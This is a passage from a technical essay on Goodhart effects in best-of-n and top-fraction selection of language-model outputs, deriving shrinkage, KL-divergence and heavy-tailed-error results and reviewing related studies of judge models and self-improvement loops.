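# Regressional and extremal Goodhart effects when selecting the top-scored outputs of a language model

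## Selecting the best-scored outputs: the setting and its quantities

Developers of language models often make training data by selection. A model writes many answers, a scoring system rates them, and the model then trains on the highest-rated ones. No scoring system measures quality perfectly, so this selection is subject to Goodhart's law. A measure that tracks a goal well while people only observe it tends to track the goal less well once they select by it. Selection alone can cause two versions of this problem. In the regressional version, the top scores are partly due to luck, and in the extremal version, they go to unusual answers that the scorer misjudges.

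### From draft to training example

One source of candidate answers is self-revision, in which a model rewrites its own draft, usually after criticizing it. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes a procedure that much later work builds on. A model receives a prompt designed to provoke a harmful answer, such as a request for help getting into a neighbor's wifi, and drafts a reply that complies. The same model then follows a fixed instruction to criticize the draft against a written principle, and another to rewrite it to fix the faults. The prompt and the rewrite form one training example, and the draft and critique are discarded. Fine-tuning, a further round of training on a comparatively small set of examples, then teaches a model to give the revised kind of answer straight away.

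Bai and colleagues ran this on 182,831 prompts, with four successive revisions for each and one of 16 principles chosen at random for every revision. They trained on all four revisions and, at this stage, used scores only to check the revisions, not to select them, although *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, lists adherence to safety principles as the method's filter. Harmlessness, as measured by a preference model (a model trained to predict which of two answers people prefer), rose with each revision, but Bai and colleagues warned that such scores become less well calibrated at high values.

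A score filter had appeared some months earlier, in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022). The model receives a draft and written feedback, then samples N refinements. A scoring function rates how well each refinement incorporates the feedback, and the highest-scored one goes into the fine-tuning data. Recent systems use variations of this selection rule. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *R2-Write*, keep a revision only if a judge model scores it higher than the previous version. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a data-curation tool, sends an answer that failed its quality gate back for a targeted rewrite and admits the rewrite if it passes the same gate. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, take the highest-scored candidate for every prompt. In one experiment, the candidates include existing answers, a softened rewrite and an outright refusal.

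Not every pipeline in this family filters by score. In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first fine-tune on records of draft, critique and revision, in which a larger model decides whether the draft needs revising. They use a judge's comparisons only in the reinforcement learning that follows. Still, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes fine-tuning models on their own filtered output as the current trend in synthetic data. The general method of generating outputs, scoring them, selecting among them and fine-tuning on the selection is also called rejection sampling. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ranks it among the most widely used and least documented methods in the field.

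### True quality, score and error

Suppose a user asks a language model whether ibuprofen is safe to take with a blood-pressure drug, and the model's draft answer is an unqualified yes. The model then writes 16 separate revisions of the draft, guided by the principle that answers should be honest about risks. A second language model scores each revision from 0 to 10. The 16 scores have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1, and the highest is 7.8.

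The curator cares about the revision's true quality, V, defined here as the mark a careful pharmacist would give it after checking every claim. V is usually unobserved because nobody pays a pharmacist to mark every revision. Suppose the revision that scored 7.8 has a V of 6.9, and its score is higher because the judge rewarded a confident tone that the pharmacist would ignore. If another revision scored 7.3 but has a V of 7.5, the filter discards it and keeps the first.

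With S for the score and X for the error, the relation is

S = V + X.

The error is +0.9 for the winning revision and −0.2 for the better one that lost. The equation holds by definition, since X is the score minus true quality. Assumptions are needed only for claims about how X behaves, such as whether it is independent of V, how often it is very large, and whether its spread is the same for strange answers as for ordinary ones. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) use the same split, with the sign of the error reversed, in their statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They stress that what matters is the error on the selected answer rather than the scorer's average error.

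The same notation applies when a preference model or a verifier replaces the judge. A verifier is a program that checks an answer against something external, such as a set of test cases for code.

### Two selection rules

Best-of-n generates n answers to one prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. The ibuprofen example is best-of-16. A top-fraction filter pools the answers to many prompts and keeps those with scores in the top fraction p.

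Lambert illustrates the difference with five prompts and four answers to each. Keeping the best answer per prompt gives scores of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Keeping the five best answers overall replaces the fifth prompt's answer, which scored 0.6, with a second answer to the third prompt, which scored 0.7. The average score of the kept answers rises from 0.76 to 0.78, and the fifth prompt no longer appears in the training data.

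Whether that is an improvement depends on whether scores are comparable across prompts. A preference model typically learns from comparisons between two answers to the same prompt. Adding a constant to all its scores for one prompt would not change its fit to those comparisons, so nothing in the data prevents it from scoring every answer about medicines half a point higher than every answer about tax. This offset doesn't affect best-of-n, which compares only answers to the same prompt. But a top-fraction filter that pools answers across prompts would favor the answers about medicines even if they were no better, an error that ranking within each prompt avoids. *RAFT* (2023), a method that fine-tunes on the best of K answers, gives the local nature of these comparisons as one reason for treating each prompt separately. The drawback of selecting within each prompt is that it keeps a winner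 even when all n answers are bad.

### How hard a rule selects

Selection strength is how far the average score of the kept answers is above the pool's average, measured in standard deviations of the score. It is 1.8 in the example. If the scores are normally distributed, it depends only on n or p. For best-of-n, it is the expected value of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. For a filter that keeps the top fraction p, it is φ(z)/p, where z is the cutoff in standard deviations from the mean and φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z.

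KL divergence measures how far selection has moved the distribution of answers from the generator's own. Take an answer that survived selection, and ask how many times likelier the selection rule is to produce it than the generator is. The KL divergence is the average of the natural logarithm of that factor over the surviving answers, and its unit is the nat. With a top-fraction filter the calculation is immediate. Every answer above the cutoff becomes 1/p times as likely as before and everything below it disappears, so

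KL = log(1/p).

Keeping the top tenth makes each surviving answer ten times as likely, and log 10 is 2.30 nats.

With best-of-n the factor depends on rank. Let u be the share of the generator's answers that a given answer outscores. The answer wins if all n − 1 rivals score lower, which has probability uⁿ⁻¹, and it could have come up in any of n places, so selection multiplies its likelihood by n·uⁿ⁻¹. For n = 16 this factor is close to 16 for the very best answers and about 0.0005 for a median one. Among winners the average of log u is −1/n, which gives

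KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

For best-of-16 that is 1.84 nats, or a typical gain in likelihood of about sixfold.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the best-of-n formula is only an upper bound on the true divergence. They give the example of a model with two equally likely outputs, for which the divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however many samples one takes, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when each output is improbable and n is small enough that the same output rarely turns up twice, an assumption that most uses of the formula leave unstated. It should normally hold for paragraph-long revisions but fails for one-word answers.

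| Rule | Selection strength (normal scores) | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 4 | 1.03 | 0.64 |
| Best of 16 | 1.77 | 1.84 |
| Best of 64 | 2.34 | 3.17 |
| Best of 100 | 2.51 | 3.62 |
| Top half | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Top tenth | 1.75 | 2.30 |
| Top sixteenth | 1.97 | 2.77 |
| Top hundredth | 2.67 | 4.61 |

Returns diminish quickly as n grows. Going from 16 revisions to 64 quadruples the compute needed for generation but raises the average winning score by only a little over half a standard deviation. The divergence also grows slowly. Reaching 10 nats takes an n of around 60,000, according to a 2022 OpenAI post on the mathematics of best-of-n.

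Best-of-16 is also a weaker rule than keeping the top sixteenth of a large pool, although both keep one answer in 16. Best-of-16 keeps the top answer from every batch, even when a pool-wide cutoff would reject all 16. This comparison assumes that scores have the same distribution for every prompt. If the distributions differ, the pool's standard deviation includes the differences between prompts, so a strength of 1.75 in the pool is not equivalent to a strength of 1.75 among answers to a single prompt.

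The best-of-n figures also assume that the n answers are independent draws from one distribution. This holds for sixteen separate rewrites of the same draft, but not for four successive revisions, each made from the last, or for a pool of answers deliberately chosen to contrast with each other.

Best-of-16 and the top tenth have almost the same selection strength, yet their divergences differ by nearly half a nat. This is because a hard cutoff excludes everything below the line and treats all the answers above it alike, while best-of-n favors higher scores gradually. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) warns against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimization between different methods. Within one method it remains a useful gauge of optimization, but it doesn't measure improvement, since a scorer that ranked revisions alphabetically would produce the same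 1.84 nats at n = 16 as an excellent judge.

### Goodhart's law and the two effects

The economist Charles Goodhart stated his law in a 1975 paper on British monetary management, writing that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". Several mechanisms fit this description. Scott Garrabrant distinguished four of them in a December 2017 post, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) developed them further in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*.

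In their formal model, a regulator has a goal G but can act only on a proxy M, and permits only the states s for which M(s) ≥ c, where c is a threshold the regulator chooses. With the score as proxy and true quality as goal, this is a top-fraction filter. Best-of-n also fits, except that the threshold is the best score among the other n − 1 outputs, so it varies from batch to batch. Two of the four types, causal and adversarial, require more than a threshold. In the causal type, an intervention breaks the link between proxy and goal, and in the adversarial type, an agent with different goals exploits the proxy.

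The regressional effect occurs because selecting for high scores also favors answers that the scorer overrated by chance. The true quality of the chosen answers therefore tends to be lower than their scores, even when the scorer's errors average zero over the whole pool.

The extremal effect occurs when selection reaches answers for which the usual relation between score and true quality no longer holds. For example, a judge that scores ordinary revisions accurately might give its highest score to one that repeats the principle in every sentence, a kind of answer on which nobody had checked the judge's scores.

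## Why random error makes the top scores too high

Ordinary imprecision in the scorer is enough to cause the regressional effect, even when the winning answers are not unusual. The effect appears in the simplest case, where true quality and error are independent and both normally distributed, and one can calculate its exact size in that case.

### How much of a high score to believe

Suppose that V has mean μ and variance σ_V², and that X has mean zero and variance σ_X². Scores then also average μ. Because the variances of independent quantities add, the variance of the scores is σ_V² + σ_X², and reliability is the share of it that comes from true quality:

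h = σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_X²).

The curator sees a score S and wants the average V of all outputs with that score. Guess that the score predicts an amount h(S − μ) of the output's quality above the mean, and call whatever remains W:

W = V − μ − h(S − μ).

The guess is right if W has nothing to do with S. The covariance of V with S is σ_V², because X is independent of V, and the covariance of S with itself is σ_V² + σ_X². The covariance of W with S is therefore σ_V² − h(σ_V² + σ_X²), which is zero by the definition of h. For jointly normal variables, zero covariance means independence. So W averages zero at every score, and

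E[V | S] = μ + h(S − μ).

Statisticians call this shrinkage, because the best estimate of an output's quality is its score pulled toward the mean. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* also proves that the formula is approximately right whatever the shape of the error distribution, as long as quality is normally distributed and the errors stay within a narrow range.

In the ibuprofen example, the winner scored 7.8 against a mean of 6. If half the variance comes from true quality, the winner's expected quality is 6 + 0.5 × 1.8 = 6.9, which matches the quality given in the example. The discarded revision that scored 7.3 has an expected quality of 6.65, although its true quality was 7.5. Individual outputs vary around their expected quality, here with a standard deviation of 0.5, so one difference this large in a batch of 16 is not surprising.

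Best-of-n and the top-fraction filter depend on nothing except the scores, so the formula also holds for the average of whatever they keep. With "gain" meaning the distance above the pool's average,

true gain = h × score gain,

and the remaining (1 − h) × score gain is overstatement. Breeders of plants and animals know this as the breeder's equation, R = h²S. There S is how far the chosen parents exceed the population's average on some trait, R is how far their offspring exceed it, and h² is heritability, the counterpart of what is written h here. If a breeder keeps wheat plants that are 10 cm taller than average and heritability is 0.3, the next generation is about 3 cm taller.

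### An unbiased scorer still overrates the winners

If a judge's errors come entirely from random sampling, averaging a thousand of its scores for any one of the 16 revisions would give almost exactly that revision's true quality. The judge is therefore unbiased on each revision. But if it scores each revision once and the curator keeps the one with the highest score, that score is too high on average.

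Random errors cancel over many scores of the same output, but not over many outputs with the same high score, because positive errors are overrepresented among those outputs. If quality and error both have variance 1, an output that scored 2 above the mean might have a quality of 2 and no error, or a quality of 1 and an error of +1. The second combination is 2.7 times as likely, since moderately good outputs are much more common than excellent ones. It is also about 55 times as likely as a quality of 3 with an error of −1.

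Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave the general form of the result for decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen option will on average turn out worse than its estimate. This doesn't depend on normal distributions. The highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option. On average, the best option's estimate equals its true value, which is at least as high as the true value of the chosen option.

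Expected disappointment is larger when the options are closer in true value. With three options that are all worth exactly zero and errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85, all of it error. If the true values are 1 apart, expected disappointment falls to 0.54, and the best option has the highest estimate 73 percent of the time. At a spacing of 3, expected disappointment is only 0.07, because the best option nearly always has the highest estimate. These figures come from the correction that Smith and Winkler (2007) published after finding an error in their simulation. The original article gave 0.22 for a spacing of 1. Sixteen rewrites of the same draft may well be close in quality, which would make the problem worse.

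Manheim and Garrabrant call the regressional effect the most fundamental of their four types because it arises with any inexact measure. A more accurate scorer reduces the overstatement but can't remove it.

### Best-of-16 with a scorer that is half noise

Let quality and error each have variance 1, so that h is 0.5. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. Best-of-16 has a selection strength of 1.77, so the expected score gain is 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50. On average, the winner's true quality is above the pool's mean by half of that gain, or 1.25, and its score overstates its quality by the other 1.25.

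A perfect scorer would have picked the best of the 16 revisions, with an expected quality of 1.77. The noisy scorer therefore lowers the expected quality of the curator's pick by 0.52, much less than the overstatement of 1.25. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on selecting treatments in randomized experiments, distinguishes these two quantities. The loss of 0.52 is regret, the shortfall against the best option, and it depends only on which option is selected. The overstatement matters to someone who uses the winning score as a measurement, for instance to report how good a dataset is.

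The noisy scorer gained 1.25 of a possible 1.77, or 71 percent. For any n, this fraction equals the correlation between score and quality, r = √h = 0.71. The noisy scorer gains h × κ × σ_S and the perfect one gains κ × σ_V, where κ is the selection strength and σ_S and σ_V are the standard deviations of score and quality. Dividing the first gain by the second gives r.

The results in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) match this prediction to within six percentage points for all five judge models tested. Each judge picked the best of four answers to about 500 prompts, with a stored reference score standing in for true quality. GPT-5.2's scores had a correlation of 0.70 with the reference among answers to the same prompt, and its choices achieved 69 percent of the gain from perfect selection. Llama-3.3-70B had a correlation of 0.23 and achieved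 19 percent. The other three judges had correlations of 0.27, 0.42 and 0.47 and achieved 24, 48 and 44 percent, respectively.

When selecting among answers to the same prompt, only the correlation between judge and reference scores within that prompt matters. In Landesberg's main experiment, with 5,000 prompts, a GPT-5 judge had a correlation of 0.47 over all answers but only 0.27 within prompts, and it achieved 21 percent of the possible gain. Most of the variance in scores, 74 percent for the judge and 81 percent for the reference, was between prompts. The judge identified fairly well which prompts drew poor answers from every model, but this doesn't help choose between answers to the same prompt. The judge also used only about 20 distinct scores, so two thirds of the pairs within a prompt tied, and the choice between them was random.

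Those four answers came from different models and system prompts. A pilot was closer to the usual best-of-n because it drew several answers from one model. In the pilot, selection achieved only 2 percent of the possible gain, despite an overall correlation of 0.70. Its 24 prompts are too few to establish the true figure, but the result is a reason not to assume that the larger experiment's numbers apply to near-identical rewrites.

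### Reliability from pairwise agreement

Developers seldom report the correlation between scores and true quality. They more often report pairwise agreement, the share of pairs in which the scorer prefers the better output. For normal quality and error, one figure converts into the other:

agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

We can derive the formula by representing the difference in quality and the difference in score as two arrows, separated by an angle whose cosine is r. A random pair of outputs is a third arrow pointing in a random direction. The sign of each difference depends on whether the third arrow points toward or away from the corresponding arrow. The two signs disagree for a share of directions equal to the angle divided by π. With r = 0.71, the angle is 45 degrees, so the scorer ranks 75 percent of pairs correctly, compared with 50 percent if its scores were unrelated to quality.

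| Pairwise agreement | r | h | Score gain | True gain | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.10 | 5.71 | 0.55 | 5.17 |
| 70% | 0.59 | 0.35 | 3.00 | 1.04 | 1.97 |
| 75% | 0.71 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 80% | 0.81 | 0.65 | 2.18 | 1.43 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.86 | 1.68 | 0.18 |

The table gives gains for best-of-16 selection, in standard deviations of true quality. Lower agreement increases the overstatement far more than it reduces the true gain. Going from 90 to 70 percent agreement reduces the true gain by a little over a third but makes the overstatement eleven times as large.

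Published agreement rates give a rough idea of how noisy current judges are, which depends heavily on the task. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models released up to April 2026. On MT-Bench, where human experts labeled the comparisons, the models agreed with the labels 79 to 85 percent of the time, which corresponds to an r of 0.79 to 0.89. On JudgeBench, where the labels record objective correctness, agreement ranged from 64.5 to 96.4 percent, or an r of 0.44 to 0.99.

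These conversions probably overstate how well the judges would do in best-of-n. Norman and colleagues' MT-Bench figures leave out pairs that the human labelers called a tie, and close pairs are the hardest to judge. Landesberg's main experiment gives an idea of how much this matters. The GPT-5 judge agreed with the reference on 67.6 percent of the pairs that neither of them scored as a tie. The formula would convert that to an r of 0.53, about twice the measured 0.27. When unresolved ties were counted as half right, agreement was 55.2 percent, slightly below the 59 percent that an r of 0.27 implies.

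### Stricter selection still raises true quality

As long as h is positive, expected quality rises with the score. Raising the cutoff removes the lowest-scored remaining outputs, which also have the lowest expected quality, so the average quality of the rest goes up. Raising n in best-of-n has the same effect. With h at 0.5, going from 16 revisions to 64 raises the score gain from 2.50 to 3.31 and the true gain from 1.25 to 1.66. The overstatement grows by as much as the true gain does, but it never reduces the true gain.

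Selecting from 100 revisions with the noisy scorer gives a true gain of 1.77, the same as selecting from 16 with a perfect scorer. In this model, the curator must therefore generate about six times as many revisions to get the same result when the scores are noisy.

So the regressional effect alone never justifies loosening a filter to raise average quality, though a curator may loosen it for other reasons, such as needing more examples. If true quality falls as selection becomes stricter, something other than independent normal error must be causing the decline. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* draws this inference from its own experiments, in which true quality first rose and then fell. The cause must be either errors with a different distribution, which can change the conclusion entirely, or another kind of Goodhart effect.

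### The scorer looks worse among the outputs it selected

Suppose the curator keeps the top tenth of a pool and pays the pharmacist to mark those outputs as a check on the scorer. The correlation between score and quality is 0.71 in the whole pool but only about 0.38 among the kept outputs, although the scorer is the same.

This is range restriction, a well-known effect in educational testing. True quality is the sum of a part that the score predicts and a remainder, W, that is independent of the score. When true quality and the error both have variance 1, each part has a standard deviation of 0.71 in the whole pool. The selected outputs have a narrower range of scores, so the standard deviation of the predictable part falls to 0.29, while that of W stays at 0.71. The correlation between score and true quality among the selected outputs is therefore 0.29 / √(0.29² + 0.71²) = 0.38.

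The slope of the shrinkage formula doesn't change, so among the kept outputs an extra point of score still goes with half a point of quality on average. The curator should therefore use the h of the whole pool to estimate how good the kept outputs are. Squaring the 0.38 would give 0.14 and make the outputs look much worse than they are.

Widening the range has the opposite effect. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful answers to the comparison, the judge's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, but the judge was no better at telling apart the answers that were hard to rank.

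Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows that a related statistic, KR-20, can vary widely even when a scorer's error rate is fixed. KR-20 is a standard coefficient of internal consistency that people often read as a test's reliability. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked short science answers against ten-item checklists and got 4.72 percent of the verdicts wrong. When Zhu simulated a scorer with that error rate on sets of answers with different spreads in quality, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. On the real answers, KR-20 was 0.52 for both Haiku's marks and error-free marks, so it did not measure the judge's accuracy.

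Reliability therefore depends on both the scorer and the pool. An h measured on answers from many different models is likely to be too high for 16 rewrites of one draft, because the rewrites vary less in quality while the judge's errors may be just as large.

### Errors that average out and errors that return

Random error can vary between runs or stay fixed for each text. A judge model that samples its verdicts may give the same revision a 7 on one run and an 8 on the next. A trained preference model gives the same text the same score every time, so if it overrates a confident tone, rerunning it repeats the error. A fixed error is still luck from the curator's point of view, because some revisions happen to have the tone that the scorer overrates and others don't. The shrinkage formula applies to both kinds, as long as the error is independent of true quality across the pool.

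The distinction matters once the curator scores an output more than once. Averaging m scores divides the variance of the run-to-run error by m and leaves the fixed error alone:

h = σ_V² / (σ_V² + fixed variance + run-to-run variance / m).

If the error variance of 1 in the best-of-16 example is split equally between the two kinds, averaging five scores per revision raises h from 0.50 to 0.63 and the true gain from 1.25 to 1.40. As the number of reruns grows, h approaches 0.67 and the true gain approaches 1.44.

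Rescoring only the winner is also an incomplete check, because some of the error is fixed and stays the same however many times the output is rescored. In this example, a second score for the winner would average 1.87 above the mean, down from 2.50. That drop accounts for half of the overstatement, and fixed error accounts for the other half. A deterministic preference model would give 2.50 again, so rescoring would reveal none of the overstatement.

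An error that is the same for every output doesn't affect selection, because it cancels in every comparison. Zhu's judge was too lenient by about half a checklist item per answer, which inflated the scores but by itself wouldn't change their order. Errors that favor some answers over others do harm selection, and they tend to cluster. Five of the 130 checklist items in Zhu's data accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors.

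High consistency between runs is therefore weak evidence of accuracy. Norman and colleagues found that two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a test-retest reliability of at least 0.95 on repeated comparisons, although both had a strong bias related to the order of the two answers. Earlier studies that they cite found that judges repeat their verdict more than 95 percent of the time at a temperature of 0, which removes most of the randomness from sampling, and as little as 70 percent of the time at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature makes a judge's verdicts more repeatable but doesn't correct its fixed mistakes.

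Voting has the same limit. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that predictions of the accuracy of juries made up of similar judges were typically off by eight or nine percentage points when they assumed independent errors. Allowing for the correlation between the judges' errors reduced this to less than one point. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes a similar point about benchmarks scored by language models, where disagreement between judges adds error that more test questions cannot reduce.

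Separate data don't always help either. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model of the wrong form predicts a large benefit from the treatment it recommends, even though the real benefit is zero, and splitting the sample doesn't prevent the error.

### A test with models that rewrite their own instructions

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) is the most direct test of these formulas on language models. Its loop selects instructions rather than answers. In each round, a Qwen model receives its current instruction, a description of the task and four examples it got wrong, and writes four new versions of the instruction. The loop tests each version on a small set of questions and replaces the current instruction with the best new version if that version scores higher. Hu and Tang call this rule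 greedy acceptance.

In this setting V is an instruction's accuracy over all questions of the task, and S is its accuracy on the small set. Answers are marked against an answer key rather than by a judge, so nearly all the error in S comes from which questions happen to be in the small set. The loop therefore tests the regressional effect with little other error present, but it is an easier case than scoring by a judge, whose errors may not be as well behaved as sampling error. Hu and Tang approximated V with 600 further questions per task that were not used in the selection. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 intents (Banking77) and grade-school math (GSM8K).

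The first rewrite often helped on TREC, where it replaced the bare instruction "Classify the question." After that, only 4 to 39 percent of rewrites were better than the instruction they were meant to replace, depending on the model and task. The average later rewrite lowered held-out accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 percentage points. The breeder's equation measures gain from the average of the candidates, so when that average is well below the current instruction, the winner can be truly better than the other three rewrites and still be worse than the current instruction.

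To check the shrinkage formula, Hu and Tang repeatedly split the 600 questions into a small selection set and a held-out remainder. They picked each round's best rewrite on the selection set and measured its advantage over the round's average on both parts. With 16 selection questions, the held-out advantage was only 1 to 51 percent of the advantage measured on the selection set. The range is wide because reliability depends on how much the rewrites in the pool differ in true accuracy. The standard deviation of the four rewrites' true accuracies was only 0.6 points in one setting and 8.2 in another. Across nine settings and selection sets of 8 to 256 questions, the normal model predicted the ratio of held-out to measured advantage with an average error of 0.064. Using the actual distribution of effects cut this error to 0.034. The normal model overestimated reliability where a few rewrites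 were extremely bad.

A pre-registered study then ran complete loops of 20 rounds. With 16 questions in the selection set, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on that set than on held-out questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. This is about the drop one would expect, because using 16 times as many questions cuts the standard deviation of sampling error to a quarter. On Banking77, loops with 16 questions recorded an average improvement of 12.5 points on the selection set, but held-out accuracy ended 0.6 points below where it started.

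Reducing the noise produced better instructions on some tasks. On TREC, increasing the number of questions from 16 to 256 raised the held-out gain from 13.7 to 24.2 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 14.0 to 20.4 points for the 7-billion-parameter model. On GSM8K it made no clear difference, and no version of the loop gained more than 3.1 points.

Keeping a rewrite only if it scores better than the current instruction also adds a bias. Suppose a single rewrite is truly worse than the current instruction by one standard deviation of the error. Its measured gain is right on average across all tests, but when it passes, the measured gain is too high by an average of 1.53 standard deviations. Hu and Tang accounted for this bias when they predicted how much replacements made in the first round would be overstated. With 16 questions, they predicted 9.0 points and observed an average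 of 9.1, although the predictions for individual settings were off by several points in both directions.

In later rounds the predicted overstatement was 9.7 points, but the observed one was 5.2. The loop used the same 16 questions throughout, so an instruction whose score was inflated by luck kept that inflated score. The overstatement was probably smaller than predicted because each new rewrite had to beat a score that was already inflated. This hidden threshold may also block real improvements. Drawing fresh questions every round would avoid this, but in the one setting where Hu and Tang tried it, with three runs, the final gain was lower.

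The overstatement also appeared in established tools. GEPA, a program that improves prompts by trial and error, gained 45.0 points on TREC when measured on 16 validation questions, but only 18.5 on held-out questions. The difference of 26.5 points was nearly twice what the formula predicted. GEPA builds new candidates from those that scored well on the same validation questions, so luck can accumulate in its pool before the final choice.

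Hu and Tang also tested three stricter acceptance rules. The first required a statistically significant improvement. The second shrank the measured gains using data from a pilot study and accepted a rewrite only if its estimated true gain was positive. The third chose the best rewrite on half of the questions and confirmed it on the other half. For single decisions on fresh questions, the shrinkage rule was better than greedy acceptance by 0.77 points with 16 questions. Over complete runs, none of the rules beat greedy acceptance overall. With 16 questions, the shrinkage rule ended an average of 2.1 points behind it and the confirmation rule 1.6 points behind, but neither difference was statistically significant. On TREC, the significance rule scored 7.4 points lower than greedy acceptance with the smaller model and 12.3 points lower with the larger one.

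Part of the reason is that when all candidates in a round are equally reliable, shrinking their scores toward the average changes the estimate of how good the best one is but not which one ranks first. Shrinkage can therefore only help by making the loop reject a replacement, and a loop that rejects more rewrites also rejects some that would have helped.

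## When the distribution of errors changes the conclusion

Stricter selection always raises average true quality when error is normal and independent of quality. The errors of a judge or a preference model may not meet these conditions, and if either condition is not met, stricter selection may not always raise it.

### One extreme value or two moderate ones

Suppose quality and error both have a standard normal distribution, and an answer scores 10 above the pool's average. The score might consist of 5 points of quality and 5 of error, or of 10 points of error alone. The normal density is proportional to exp(−x²/2), so the even split has a relative likelihood of exp(−25) and the all-error split exp(−50), which makes the even split about 72 billion times as likely.

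Now suppose both densities are proportional to exp(−√|x|), which falls much more slowly. For a score of 10, error alone is 3.7 times as likely as the even split, and for a score of 100 it is 63 times as likely. The blog post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains that a large sum of two light-tailed variables usually has substantial contributions from both, while a large sum of two heavy-tailed variables usually contains one extreme value and one ordinary value. The exponential distribution is the boundary case, in which every way of dividing the sum into two positive parts is equally likely.

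*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses the standard definition of a heavy-tailed error X, which is that exp(λx)·P(X > x) → ∞ as x grows, for every λ > 0. This means that the chance of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Lognormal, Student's t and power-law distributions are heavy-tailed, while normal distributions are light-tailed.

### Selection in the limit

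Kwa and colleagues proved two theorems about outputs that score above a threshold t, which are the outputs a top-fraction filter keeps. Both theorems assume that V and X are independent and that V has a finite mean.

Theorem 5 covers heavy-tailed error. X must be subexponential, a slightly stronger property than being heavy-tailed: when the sum of two independent errors is very large, one of them almost always accounts for nearly all of it. The tail of X must also be heavier than the tail of V by more than a linear factor, so that tᵖ·P(V > t)/P(X > t) → 0 for some p > 1. Then

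E[V | S ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞.

If large errors are common enough, the outputs that pass a strict enough filter are on average no better than the pool. For example, when the chance of an error exceeding x falls as 1/x³, an output with a quality of 2 is about twice as likely to pass a threshold of 10 as an output with a quality of 0, because it needs an error of 8 rather than 10. At a threshold of 100, the errors needed are 98 and 100, and the better output is only 6 percent more likely to pass. With standard normal error, the better output would be about 80 million times as likely to pass at a threshold of 10, and its advantage would keep growing as the threshold rose.

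Theorem 6 covers light-tailed error. If P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) → 0, as it does for normal error, and quality has no upper bound, then

E[V | S > t] → ∞ as t → ∞.

True quality often has an upper bound, since an answer can't be better than fully correct. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) works out the limits for that case. With normal error, the expected quality of the highest-scored answers approaches the maximum. With Laplace error, which has exponential tails, it levels off somewhere between the average and the maximum. With heavy-tailed error, it returns to the average.

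They also found the exact condition under which a higher score never means lower expected quality, whatever the distribution of quality. The error density must be log-concave, meaning that the curve of its logarithm never bends upward. Normal errors meet this condition, but errors don't have to be normal to meet it. For any error density that isn't log-concave, there is some distribution of quality for which expected quality falls as the score rises.

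If error is independent of quality, a filter can't do worse than random choice, even when the error is heavy-tailed. An output of quality v passes a threshold t with probability P(X ≥ t − v), where X is the error. This probability never falls as v rises, so the kept outputs are on average at least as good as the pool.

Best-of-n selection also avoids a danger that heavy tails create for reinforcement learning. Kwa and colleagues proved that when scores are heavy-tailed, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence by producing extreme outputs very rarely. With best-of-n, according to *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026), the average winning score grows no faster than a power of log n for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores. However, this result doesn't show how much of the score is true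 quality.

### How soon heavy tails matter

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives a rule of thumb for when stricter selection starts to do harm, which a limit theorem doesn't provide. The rule is based on a model with power-law error and quality spread evenly between 0 and 1. Selection can become counterproductive once the share kept is below √(1/r² − 1), where r is the correlation between score and quality. At r = 0.9, this threshold is about 0.48, or just under half of the outputs. Keeping only the top hundredth without falling below the threshold would require an r of about 0.99995.

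The rule leaves out constants and is too pessimistic. In the same model with r = 0.9 and an error density proportional to x^(−3.5) (the decay rate they use in their plots), average quality peaks at 0.90 when the filter keeps about the top tenth, compared with 0.74 for the top half. Stricter filtering then lowers average quality, to 0.78 for the top hundredth.

Gui and colleagues calculated the best n for answers that are right or wrong with equal probability and errors that follow a Student's t distribution. It was 5 with one degree of freedom, 11 with three and between 22 and 24 with five. These are ordinary values of n, so heavy tails could matter in practice. Accuracy falls slowly at first as n rises past the best value. With three degrees of freedom and an error scale of 1, the top-scored answer is correct about 72 percent of the time at n = 11, 66 percent at n = 100 and 58 percent at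 n = 1,000.

### Errors that depend on quality

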